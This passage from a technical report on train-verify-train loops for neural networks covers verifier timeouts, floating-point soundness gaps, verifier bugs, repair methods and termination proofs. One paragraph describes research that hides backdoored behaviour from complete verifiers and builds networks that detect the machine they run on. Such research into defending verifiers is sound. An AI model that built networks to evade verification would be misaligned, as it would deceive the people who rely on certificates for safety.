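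So for a network of this size, the verifier no longer stops the loop. It can still stop the loop for image classifiers, even those trained to be easy to prove robust. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six such classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%.

Timeouts can change which network looks better. For one CIFAR-10 setting, Kaulen trained a standard network and a wider one. The verifier proved the standard network correct and robust on 66.0% of images and timed out on 6.6%. For the wider network, it proved this on 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. If the networks were robust on every image that timed out, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%. The wider network, which was also more accurate, might therefore be more robust.

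### What survives retraining

A certificate depends on the network's exact parameters because they determine every bound in it. If retraining changes the small network's output to y = ReLU(x) − 1.06·ReLU(x), the rule y > −0.3 still holds on [0, 1], since the lowest output is −0.06. But the old proof fails on its last piece, from 0.75 to 1, where the lower bound is now 0.75 − 1.06 = −0.31.

The old split is still useful, though. The first three pieces pass with the new weights, and the last passes once it is cut in half. Checking the four old pieces and the two new halves takes six calculations. Starting again from the whole interval and halving it as needed takes nine, because it repeats the three coarse attempts that failed the first time.

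Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) built a verifier on this idea in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. It reuses the tree of splits from the original network as the starting point for verifying the updated one. On average this made verification 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu. If each extra level of splitting doubles the work, a 3.8-fold speedup allows about two more levels in the same time. This helps in a loop with many rounds, but it isn't enough when a proof needs many more levels.

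Another approach is to prove the rule for a whole range of parameters in advance, so that any update within the range keeps the certificate. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) develops methods for finding such ranges. In the small network, the four-piece proof of y > −0.3 has 0.05 to spare. If each of the two output weights changes by up to δ, the lower limit on the last piece becomes

0.75(1 − δ) − (1 + δ) = −0.25 − 1.75δ,

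which stays above −0.3 as long as δ is less than about 0.028. Any retraining that keeps both weights within that distance needs no new proof.

Neither approach fits the loop perfectly. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the network has no certificate for that rule, so there is no complete proof to reuse. The verifier may have already proved some pieces, but an early-exit verifier can stop before it has proved many. The savings are clearer when a network has to obey several rules. If a developer retrains an ACAS Xu network because it breaks property 8, the retraining voids the certificates for its other properties. Keeping the parameters within a safe range could preserve those certificates, but the change needed to fix property 8 may lie outside that range.

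### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

A mathematical proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of nearly every operation. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. If x = 1, a node that computes (16,777,216 + x) − 16,777,216 therefore outputs 0 instead of 1. If the computer does the subtraction first and then adds x, the output is 1. The same network can therefore give different answers on machines that add in different orders.

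Verifiers also round numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated their equations if it exceeded one millionth, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct result.

People can exploit these gaps. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradict a complete verifier's claims about an ordinary trained network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network whose very large and very small numbers made the verifier miss a hidden behaviour. They could also add this backdoor to other networks.

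A verifier can account for its own rounding and still be wrong about the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between bounding a network's exact output and bounding the output that a real machine computes. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly, and they found that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these networks.

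A developer who trains a network honestly is unlikely to produce a backdoor of this kind, but borderline cases do occur without an attacker. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke the rule on one machine and not on another. For 2026 the organisers chose a reference program for running the networks. If a counterexample breaks the rule there only when they allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. A developer can guard against ordinary rounding by proving a slightly stricter rule than needed, with a margin larger than the error the deployed machine could make.

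### Errors in verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and can be wrong. In 2026 the organisers recorded 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Most were not false proofs. Agate, a new tool, accounts for 955 of them, and its developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out. NeuralSAT had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck had none.

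False proofs are harder to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can penalise a claimed proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which they could find an attack, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's score doesn't show whether its result is a large advance or a mistake.

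The 2025 results include a clearer failure by the tool SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and reports that a rule holds if it finds no violation. It is a falsifier by this report's definitions, and its developer says its safety results are unsound. With a tolerance of one millionth for checking counterexamples, the organisers counted 403 of its answers on the sentence classifiers as wrong.

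To catch such errors, the competition now includes benchmarks with known answers, such as the 3-SAT networks, and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. A more direct remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. Davis and colleagues instead proved that the splitting procedure in the verifier VERAPAK always stops and never loses part of the input region. Their proof covers a model of the procedure that uses real numbers, whereas the actual program is written in Python and rounds its numbers. They test the program against the model on generated inputs, which increases confidence that the two match but does not prove it.

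## The retraining step: removing counterexamples, and how often it has worked

When the verifier returns a real counterexample, the developer has to change the network so that it follows the rule there and at every earlier counterexample. Some methods only make these violations less likely, while others are guaranteed to remove them. One method can guarantee that the network follows the rule over a whole region, which would make further rounds unnecessary.

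### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The simplest method is to add each counterexample to the training set with a correct output and train again, as Pulina and Tacchella did with their false alarms. This doesn't guarantee that the violation disappears, because training minimises the average error and one more example barely changes the average.

Suppose a model predicts the same number c for every input, and its training data has 99 outputs of 0 and one of 10. The squared error is smallest when c is the average, 0.1. If the rule is that every prediction must be within 6 of the correct output, the example with output 10 breaks it, with an error of 9.9. Adding a second copy of that example raises c to only about 0.2. Any c from 4 to 6 would satisfy the rule, but the developer would have to add 65 copies in all to raise c to 4.

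The developer may also not know the correct output. Wei, Jia and colleagues, in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023), give the example of a network that must output less than 10 whenever its input is less than 10. If it outputs 20 for the input 5, that is wrong, but the rule doesn't specify the correct output. In such cases they add a penalty to the loss, here max(f(x) − 10, 0), to push the output towards the permitted range.

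Their system, Ouroboros, also collects more data in each round. Its verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the input space, and the system adds samples around each one. Before verifying the retrained network, the system tests it on some of the old counterexamples and resumes training if it fails. In one test, adding data in this way produced a verified database index in 4 hours, while training with a penalty on the verifier's bounds had not succeeded after 24 hours.

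### Training under constraints

The developer can instead treat each counterexample as a condition that the new parameters must meet. Let J(θ) be the training loss, and let g(θ, x) be zero or positive when the output for x obeys the rule and negative when it doesn't. The task is then to

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every xᵢ on the list.

SpecRepair, which Bauer-Marquart and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with a penalty. It minimises

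J(θ) + μ · Σᵢ max(0, −g(θ, xᵢ))

and raises the weight μ if any counterexample remains. In the example with 100 outputs, where J is the average squared error, the penalty for the last example is μ · max(0, 4 − c). Once μ reaches 7.8, the minimum is at exactly c = 4, so a single counterexample does the work of 65 extra copies.

It works this well because the loss in the example is convex, with a single valley. The loss of a neural network is not, so gradient descent can get stuck before it has removed every counterexample. Sometimes it can't even start. Boetius and colleagues give an example with a single parameter θ and the rule

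ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1 ≥ 0.

If θ = 2 and x = 3, both ReLUs output 0 and the left-hand side is −1. Small changes to θ leave it at −1, so the slope is zero and gradient descent doesn't move θ. Increasing μ doesn't help, because it only multiplies that zero. Yet setting θ to 4 or −1 would remove this counterexample.

Gradient retraining can also undo earlier work. If the developer trains only on the newest counterexample, the network may start breaking the rule at an old one, so the loop keeps a list of them all. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes the same problem for the network's main task, where training on a small set of faulty inputs may erase what the network learned from the original data. Retraining on everything reduces that risk, but it can take days or weeks and introduce new faults, and the original data may be private or lost. If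 gradient descent fails, the developer doesn't know whether a repair is impossible or a different learning rate would have found one.

### Solving for the new weights

Goldberger and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by using a verifier to search for the weights. If the search finishes, it either finds weights that correct every listed input or proves that no change to the chosen layer can. But searching a hidden layer takes a great deal of computation, because each weight affects both a node's value and which inputs turn the node on.

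A small network from Sotoudeh and Thakur shows why this matters. For x ≥ 0, it computes

y = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x),

which gives −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. We want to bring the first output down to between −1 and −0.8 and the second up to between −0.2 and 0. Only the second ReLU is on at x = 0.5, and both are on at x = 1.5. If those states stayed fixed, we could change the weights to get

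y = ReLU(2.133x − 1) − ReLU(1.6x)

and the outputs would be −0.8 and −0.2, as required. But with its new weight, the first ReLU turns on at about x = 0.47 instead of x = 1. The output at 0.5 is therefore −0.73, which breaks the rule. The change that corrects one input has spoiled the other.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prevent this by making two copies of the network. The original copy determines which nodes are on, and the other uses the new weights to compute the values. The output then depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the second copy. Standard software can therefore efficiently solve a linear program to find the smallest change to that layer that corrects all the listed inputs, or prove that no such change exists. In the example, the two-copy network outputs exactly −0.8 and −0.2.

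The result is no longer an ordinary neural network, though, and its output can jump where a node turns on. Here it jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at x = 1. To keep the ordinary architecture, we can add conditions to the linear program that fix the state of each node at the listed inputs. One solution is

y = ReLU(2.2x − 1.1) − ReLU(1.6x),

which meets both requirements without a second copy. The total change to the weights and biases is 1.9, compared with 1.73 for the two-copy version. The extra conditions can also exclude every repair when the only ones available would turn some node on or off.

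The two-copy design also lets the developer repair a whole region. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many pieces and is linear on each, so linear limits on the output hold throughout a piece if they hold at every corner. Changing the weights in the second copy does not move the pieces, so the developer can list the corners once and solve a single linear program. The solution comes with a certificate for the region, so no further rounds are needed.

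Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a digit classifier that is 96.5% accurate on ordinary images and 20% accurate on foggy ones. Their method can repair it for every amount of fog between a clear image and its foggy version, because those images form a line in the input space. But finding the network's linear pieces is practical only for lines and two-dimensional regions. The ACAS Xu properties cover regions with up to five dimensions, so the method could certify a two-dimensional slice of property 2 but not the whole property.

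Researchers are still extending provable repair. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), for example, applies it to fairness. Other recent methods aim to improve a network without a guarantee. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that repairing selected nodes of an MNIST classifier raised its accuracy under a common attack from 3.5% to 73.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 97.7% to 97.0%. The repaired network still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images and has no certificate for the rest.

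### How often the loop has finished

Boetius and colleagues ran the loop several hundred times, using SpecRepair to remove the counterexamples. They compared an early-exit verifier with a worst-case verifier, which returns the counterexample that breaks the rule most. Both were modes of the same program, so differences between tools didn't distort the comparison. Each repair had a time limit of three hours for ACAS Xu and MNIST and one hour for the smaller networks.

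| Network | Rule | Repairs tried | Succeeded, worst-case | Succeeded, early-exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Property 2 | 34 | 28 | 34 |
| MNIST digits | Local robustness for 25 images | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Collision detection | Local robustness for 10 inputs | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Database index | Predicted block off by at most one | 50 | 46 | 46 |

The collision-detection network has only 20 hidden nodes and predicts whether two moving particles will collide. The database network predicts which block of a sorted list contains a given number, so it is not strictly a classifier.

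On ACAS Xu and MNIST, the worst-case verifier usually needed fewer rounds, but the early-exit verifier usually took less time. After finding a counterexample, a worst-case verifier has to keep searching in case there is a worse one, and this added more time than the fewer rounds saved. All eight failures on these networks were worst-case runs that timed out. On the two smaller networks, the two verifiers' total times were usually within 30 seconds of each other.

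Boetius and colleagues also proved that a loop with an early-exit verifier can run forever, even on a very simple model. They saw no sign of this in practice. Repairs failed either because they ran out of time or because SpecRepair could not remove the counterexamples it had, and none of the failed repairs took an unusually large number of rounds.

Within three hours, the loop had certified property 2 for all 34 ACAS Xu networks that originally broke it, which is strong evidence against the idea that the loop rarely ends on networks of this size. Goldberger and colleagues changed only the last layer in their unfinished run, whereas SpecRepair can adjust every parameter. Software also matters, since Boetius and colleagues succeeded more often than any method in the original tests of SpecRepair, which they credit to improvements in how their program interacts with the verifier.

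The 50 out of 50 result on MNIST is less impressive than it sounds, because each repaired network was certified for only 25 of the 60,000 training images, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications this small have no practical relevance, and chose them to be able to run many repairs.

### Which failures had a solution

When a loop fails, it is usually impossible to tell whether a safe set of parameters exists. Boetius and colleagues could tell for the simple models in the second stage of their database index. After the first network picks a block of the list, one of these models predicts the number's position with a straight line, y = ax + b. The rule limits the error to 100 or 150 positions, even for numbers that fall between entries.

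The error of a straight line over an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so the rule's infinitely many constraints reduce to a finite list, with two per interval. Since the squared error is convex, quadratic programming can find the best line that satisfies them all or prove that none exists. The table shows how many of 100 models met the rule after repair, including those that already met it.

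| Method | Error at most 100 | Error at most 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros (2021 version) | 30 | 77 |
| SpecRepair | 58 | 94 |
| Quadratic programming | 72 | 97 |

At the tighter limit, 28 models had no solution, so no loop could have repaired them. SpecRepair repaired 58 of the 72 models that had a solution (81%) and Ouroboros repaired 30 (42%), so the failures among those 72 came from the method. At the looser limit, SpecRepair repaired 97% of the models that had a solution and Ouroboros repaired 79%.

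The comparison puts the loops at a disadvantage, because Boetius and colleagues allowed SpecRepair at most two rounds and Ouroboros at most five. With more rounds, both might have repaired more models. The team also had to write its own version of Ouroboros, since the original program was not public. Still, we would expect Ouroboros to score low, because it adds counterexamples to the data. Each model covers about 19,000 entries, so a few extra points barely change the fitted line.

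If a model cannot satisfy the rule, further retraining is useless, and the developer has to relax the rule or use a more flexible model. If a solution exists, a better method of removing counterexamples may find it. No comparably quick test exists for neural networks, where the worst violation can lie anywhere in the region and can move when the parameters change.

### Loops in computer systems

Wei and colleagues tried the loop on networks for five tasks in computer systems. The table gives the total time in seconds for ordinary training, a plain loop that adds one counterexample at a time, and Ouroboros.

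| Job | Ordinary training | Plain loop | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a database entry | 34 | 47 | 47 |
| Predicting how long a program will need a piece of memory | 5 | 175 | 25 |
| Estimating how many rows a query will return | 19 | 114 | 43 |
| Predicting storage delays | 3 | 90 | 47 |
| Testing whether an item belongs to a set | 1 | over 600 | 474 |

The plain loop finished four of the five jobs within the 600-second limit, and Ouroboros finished all five. For the database job, the largest network passed its first verification, so it needed no repair. The network for estimating rows passed on the second attempt. The extra samples around each counterexample accounted for most of the time saved. Checking old counterexamples before running the verifier helped mainly with set membership, where verification is slow.

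The memory and set-membership networks are classifiers, but only the memory network received a certificate in the sense used here. Its predicted category had to be at most one step from the expected one for every input covered. The set-membership rule allowed a false-positive rate of up to 2.5%, so a network could satisfy it and still give some wrong answers. Ouroboros reduced the rate from 56.2% to 2.2%. All five networks were small, with at most two hidden layers each.

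### Loops that train controllers

A controller chooses actions for a moving system, and its rules often concern what happens over many steps. Train-verify-train loops for controllers are therefore only indirect evidence about classifiers, but they show how much the outcome depends on how the developer sets up the problem.

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained a network to dock a spacecraft without exceeding a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. They trained a second network to assign a number to every state. If the verifier can prove that this number starts low, is high in every unsafe state, and keeps falling until the craft docks, the craft always docks safely. After each counterexample, they retrained both networks on points sampled around it.

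They ran the loop five times for each of five starting areas, with a 12-hour limit per run. The plain version succeeded in one of the 25 runs, for the smallest area, a square 2 metres wide. They then fixed the second network's output in the goal and unsafe regions by hand, so it no longer had to learn those values. This version succeeded for squares up to 6 metres wide, and all five runs for the 4-metre square finished, in an average of two hours. Finally, they divided the journey into stages, with a separate pair of networks for each. Nearly all of these loops finished, and five stages were enough to cover a 22-metre square in about 5.7 hours.

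In *Trainify* (2022), Jin, Tian and colleagues simplified the controller itself. They divided the possible states into boxes and trained the network to give the same action throughout each box. If a rule failed, they split the boxes where it failed and trained again. All 16 checks, on six standard control tasks, ended with a proof. Each round of verification took from about one second to 54 minutes. A larger network didn't make verification slower, because the verifier needed only the action for each box. They do not report the number of rounds.

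Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) give a complete record of a short loop in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*. Their network has one hidden layer of 16 nodes and estimates which states a moving object can reach, so it is neither a classifier nor a controller. Its error in a certain equation must stay below a limit everywhere, and they lowered the limit by 10% after each success.

| Round | Error limit | Training before verification | Verification | Result |
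|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 14 minutes | 23 minutes | Proved |
| 2 | 0.27 | None | 22 seconds | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.27 | 3 minutes | 46 minutes | Proved |
| 4 | 0.243 | None | 92 minutes | Proved |
| 5 | 0.2187 | None | 4 minutes | Counterexample |

Retraining worked after the first counterexample but not after the second, when training could no longer bring the error below the limit even at sampled points. The network may have been too small for the tighter limit, or the training may have got stuck. The developers kept the certificate for 0.243. Tightening the rule gradually, rather than starting with the strictest version, leaves a weaker guarantee in place if the loop fails.

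### The cost in accuracy

Repaired networks have often lost little accuracy. In Boetius and colleagues' experiments with the early-exit verifier, the MNIST classifier was about 97% accurate before repair and had a median accuracy of 97.5% afterwards. For ACAS Xu, they compared each repaired network with the original on more than 24 million inputs, leaving out the counterexamples. The median agreement was 99.6%, and the lowest was 96.4%.

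One ACAS Xu network, repaired with the help of a falsifier, agreed with the original on only 14.5% of inputs. The average error in its scores was 0.16, above the median of 0.11. Repairing the same network without the falsifier gave a similar error, 0.17, but 99.5% agreement, so the 14.5% may be a misprint. It could also be correct, because small changes in closely matched scores can change which advisory the network selects.

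Wei and colleagues compared accuracy before and after retraining for four of their five jobs. It rose by 1.6 percentage points for both memory and storage delays, and fell by 0.9 for row estimates and 0.4 for set membership. A rule can improve accuracy when it supplies correct information that the training data lacks. For example, the storage rule required that the predicted delay never fall as the queue grows.

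Most of these losses are smaller than those of Goldberger and colleagues' digit classifier, which lost 3 to 10 percentage points on average when they changed a single answer. Their search did not use the training data, so it did not protect the network's other answers, and they deliberately chose odd new answers. SpecRepair, by contrast, keeps the training loss in its objective, and its robustness rules mostly agree with the correct labels.

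Accuracy also doesn't fully measure the damage a repair has done. Boetius and colleagues repaired the ACAS Xu networks for property 2 alone. A repaired network could agree with the original on 99.6% of inputs and still newly violate another property somewhere in the remaining 0.4%.

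## When the loop provably ends and when it provably does not

For some models, it is possible to prove mathematically whether the train-verify-train loop always ends or can continue forever. The answer depends on which counterexamples the verifier returns and how thoroughly retraining corrects them. Test runs cannot prove either result, even if hundreds of repairs succeed or a run is still going when its developers stop it after several days.

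### One constraint for every input

Boetius and colleagues treat repair as a problem in robust optimisation, which looks for the cheapest choice that meets a requirement under every possible condition. J(θ) can now be any cost, such as the training loss or the distance from the original weights, and g(θ, x) is again negative when the network breaks the rule at x. The problem is to

minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in the input region.

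Retraining enforces only the constraints on the list, so the loop solves a series of problems that have one constraint, then two, then three.

If the loop ends, the final network has the lowest loss of any safe network. It has the lowest loss of all networks that obey the rule at the listed inputs, and every safe network is one of these. The verifier has also proved that the final network is itself safe.

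The same reasoning is useful while the loop is still running. In every round, the current network's training loss is no higher than the lowest loss of any safe network, and it can only rise as the list grows. Suppose a developer can accept a loss of at most 0.5, and the lowest loss of any correction in round seven is 0.6. Then no safe network of this design has an acceptable loss, and the developer can stop.

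Both conclusions assume that retraining finds the correction with the lowest objective value. Gradient descent may find only a local minimum, which no small change to the weights would improve. Boetius and colleagues show that if the loop ends there, the result is also a local minimum among safe networks. But a much better safe network may exist, so the developer can no longer treat the current objective value as a lower limit for all safe networks.

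### An early-exit verifier can keep the loop running forever

Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop can fail to end with a model that has one parameter:

y = θ − x, for x between 0 and 1.

The rule is y ≥ 0 and the loss is |θ|, so the safe value with the lowest loss is θ = 1. Training without the rule gives θ = 0. An early-exit verifier may return any counterexample, and in round N of this example it returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

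| Round | θ before | Counterexample | Output there | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | −1/12 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | −1/20 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | −1/30 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 | −1/10,302 | 0.4902 |

Every counterexample is real, and every retraining step removes it by raising θ as little as possible. But θ converges to 1/2 and never reaches 1, so the loop does not terminate. A worst-case verifier would return x = 1 in the first round, retraining would set θ to 1, and the loop would end.

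A real verifier is unlikely to return such an unhelpful sequence. If it picked a counterexample at random each time, the distance from θ to 1 would halve on average each round and average about a millionth after 20 rounds, but θ would still almost certainly never equal 1 exactly.

### Unbounded inputs

A worst-case verifier does not guarantee termination if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. Boetius and colleagues show this with the rule that stalled gradient descent in an earlier example:

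ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) − 1 ≥ 0, for every real number x.

This time retraining solves each removal problem exactly, minimizing ReLU(−θ). Starting from θ = 0, every x ≥ 0 is an equally bad counterexample, so the verifier can return x = 0. Correcting this counterexample requires θ to be at least 1 or at most −1. The objective is zero for every positive θ, so retraining can set θ to 1. The verifier then returns x = 1, retraining sets θ to 2, and θ keeps increasing by 1 each round without end.

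The safe value with the lowest loss is θ = −1, where the second ReLU equals 1 and the rule holds for every x. Its loss is 1, but a large enough positive θ always corrects the finite list of counterexamples with zero loss. Retraining therefore never returns −1, and in this run each round moves θ one unit further from it.

This result has limited practical relevance because typical specifications have bounded inputs. An aircraft's speed and a pixel's brightness both have limits, so counterexamples cannot diverge to infinity.

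### Models with finitely many worst cases

Boetius and colleagues prove that a loop with a worst-case verifier must end for linear models with bounded inputs. Suppose g is linear in x and the input region is a box, or another shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. A linear function on such a region has its lowest value at a corner, so the verifier can always return a corner. The retrained model already obeys the rule at every corner on the list, so each new counterexample is a new corner, and the loop ends at the latest when every corner is on the list.

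A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which allows at most 32 counterexamples for five inputs and about 10²³⁶ for a 784-pixel image. The proof covers linear regression and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs.

The rule has to be linear too, which excludes some rules of the ACAS Xu kind even when the model is linear. Suppose a rule requires weak left or weak right to score higher than "clear of conflict". For x between 0 and 1, let weak left score x, weak right score 1 − x, and "clear of conflict" always score 0.6. The rule holds at both corners, x = 0 and x = 1, because one of the turns scores 1 there. It fails at x = 0.5, where both turns score 0.5. This can happen because the rule joins its comparisons with "or". If a rule joins them with "and", as local robustness does, its worst case is still at a corner, because each comparison can be checked there separately.

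Boetius and colleagues extend the proof to a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron (a sigmoid is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1), which includes simple linear classifiers. If we increase one input of such a neuron and hold the others fixed, its output either never falls or never rises. So we can start from any worst-case input in a box and move each coordinate in turn to one of its limits without improving the result. We end at a corner that is also a worst case.

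The proof assumes that the verifier returns a corner when several inputs are equally bad, because such ties can occur. For example, a rule might require the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) to output at least 0.5 on the unit square. At (0.2, 0.8) the output is 0, the worst possible value. Moving x₁ down to 0 and x₂ up to 1 reaches the corner (0, 1) and leaves the output at 0.

Two ReLUs are enough to break the argument. The function

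ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(θ − x)

equals |x − θ| and is lowest at x = θ, which can be anywhere in the region. Retraining θ moves the lowest point, so there is no fixed, finite list of possible counterexamples.

A ReLU network with fixed weights has finitely many candidates for the worst case of a linear rule, which are the corners of its linear pieces. Retraining the hidden layers moves these corners, but retraining only the last layer does not, so the proof for linear models carries over to last-layer retraining. Goldberger and colleagues made this kind of change in their unfinished ACAS Xu run. If the rule were linear and the verifier returned the worst corner each time, such a loop would have to end, either with a certificate or with a proof that no last layer works. But 300 ReLUs can create up to 2³⁰⁰ pieces, so this guarantee puts no useful limit on the running time.

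### Bounded inputs are not enough for deeper networks

Boetius and colleagues left open whether the loop always terminates for neural networks with bounded inputs and a worst-case verifier. A later paper, *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024), still describes the loop as having no general guarantee of termination.

Research on semi-infinite programming, which studies problems with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints, suggests that the loop may not end. *Optimality-Based Discretization Methods for the Global Optimization of Nonconvex Semi-Infinite Programs* (Turan, Jäschke and Kannan, 2023) describes the same loop, called the Blankenship and Falk algorithm. If the variables and inputs are bounded, the functions are continuous and each step finds an exact solution, the objective value approaches that of the best safe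 solution, but the algorithm may not reach a safe solution in finitely many rounds.

A small ReLU network shows how this happens. For x between 0 and 1, let

y = ReLU(x − θ) + ReLU(θ − x) + 0.5 − θ,

where θ is the bias of one node that feeds the others. The rule is y ≥ 0, the original value of θ is 1, and the cost is the distance from that value. The output is lowest at x = θ, where it equals 0.5 − θ, so the nearest safe value is 0.5.

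In the first round the worst-case verifier returns x = 1. For θ below 1, the output there is 1.5 − 2θ, so the smallest correction sets θ to 0.75. The next counterexample is x = 0.75, which moves θ to 0.625, and the round after that moves it to 0.5625. Each round halves the distance between θ and 0.5, so θ never reaches 0.5. The loop doesn't end, even though the inputs and the parameter all stay between 0 and 1 and the verifier always finds the worst violation.

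In this run retraining changes only θ, whereas Boetius and colleagues asked about retraining all the weights. But if the cost function penalizes changes to the other weights heavily enough, retraining does not change them and the loop goes through the same steps. So bounded inputs and a worst-case verifier cannot guarantee termination for every ReLU network and every cost function.

This failure is milder than the one in the early-exit example, because θ approaches a safe value. After 19 rounds the worst violation is less than a millionth. On a computer using 32-bit numbers, rounding would set θ to exactly 0.5 in round 24, and the loop would stop.

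Even when the loop converges, the worst violation is not always the most useful counterexample. On a test problem with one variable, Turan and colleagues found that the Blankenship and Falk algorithm needed 27 constraints to reach the correct objective value, when one well-chosen constraint would have been enough. They propose adding the constraint that raises the objective value most, though it takes more work to find.

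*Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (2021) proves that a similar algorithm ends for convex problems, even if it solves each step only approximately. Retraining a neural network is not generally a convex problem, so this proof does not cover it.

### Correcting counterexamples with a margin

In the examples with bounded inputs, retraining leaves each corrected input on the boundary of the rule, so the next counterexample can be extremely close to an old one. A margin prevents this if the output cannot change too quickly.

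Suppose retraining must achieve g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ ε at every listed input, for some fixed ε above zero. The verifier still checks only whether g is at least zero. Suppose too that g has a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how fast it can change:

|g(θ, x) − g(θ, x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the largest difference in any single coordinate. At a new counterexample x, g is below zero, while at each listed input it is at least ε. So g differs by more than ε between x and each listed input, and x must be more than ε/L away from all of them.

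Now let the inputs lie in a box with n dimensions and sides of length D. Cut each side into ⌈DL/ε⌉ equal parts, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This divides the box into cells no wider than ε/L. No cell can contain two counterexamples, so the loop has at most

⌈DL/ε⌉ⁿ

rounds of retraining. The argument works for any real counterexample, so it covers both early-exit and worst-case verifiers.

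In the first example, y = θ − x, D and L are both 1, so a margin of 0.1 limits the loop to 10 rounds. The first counterexample, 1/6, now moves θ to about 0.267 instead of 0.167. The second counterexample from the run without a margin, 1/4, is no longer a violation, so the verifier has to return a larger one. The loop must end with θ between 1 and 1.1, so the margin may leave θ up to 0.1 higher than necessary.

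The network that kept halving its distance to 0.5 also has D = L = 1. With the same margin, a worst-case verifier returns 1, 0.7 and 0.55, and the loop ends after three rounds with θ = 0.475. The loss is 0.525 instead of 0.5.

The bound grows quickly with the number of inputs. With D = 1, L = 10, ε = 0.1 and five inputs, it is 100⁵, or 10 billion rounds. At one round per second, that many rounds would take about 317 years. For an image with 784 pixels, each of which can change by up to 0.03 in either direction, D is 0.06. With the same L and ε, the bound is 6⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁶¹⁰ rounds.

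For a small enough region, though, the bound is one round. If D is at most ε/L, which is 0.01 here, a margin of ε at one input guarantees the rule everywhere in the region. A developer who wants fewer rounds can ask for a smaller region, a slower-changing network or a larger margin, but a larger margin makes every removal problem harder.

### Two ways the guarantee can fail

The margin bound assumes that every removal succeeds. If some network satisfies the rule with margin ε everywhere, suitable weights exist in every round, but gradient descent may not find them. If no such network exists, removal may become impossible after a few rounds, even if some network satisfies the rule without a margin. The developer could then try again with a smaller ε, but this would make the bound larger.

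L must also stay below a fixed limit throughout the loop. Retraining can make a network steeper, and the following network shows what happens if nothing prevents this. Let z = ReLU(θx), with x between 0 and 1, and let

y = −z + 2·ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(z − 3).

As z rises from 0, the output falls to −1 at z = 1, climbs to 1 at z = 3, and then stays there. The rule is y ≥ −0.5. The only training example has input 1 and desired output 1, so any θ of at least 3 fits it perfectly.

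Starting from θ = 3, the worst violation is at x = 1/3, where y is −1. To remove it with no margin, retraining can raise θ to 4.5, which still fits the training example. This moves the dip to x = 2/9, so the next round raises θ to 6.75 and moves the dip to x = 4/27. Each round makes the dip narrower and pushes it closer to zero, but it never gets shallower. Requiring a margin of 0.1 only changes θ's growth factor per round from 1.5 to 1.6. The steepest slope is θ, so no fixed L bounds it for the whole run.

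Changing the other weights could remove the dip, and a loop that happened to do this would end. But changing θ alone satisfies the list with zero training loss, so the loop need not change any other weight.

A limit on the weights would force this loop to end. Suppose retraining can change only θ, without a margin, and θ cannot exceed 10. Correcting the third counterexample by raising θ would require a θ of 10.125, so the best remaining choice is a θ of zero or less. The network then outputs 0 for every input, which satisfies the rule but misses the training example by 1, so the loop ends by certifying a useless network.

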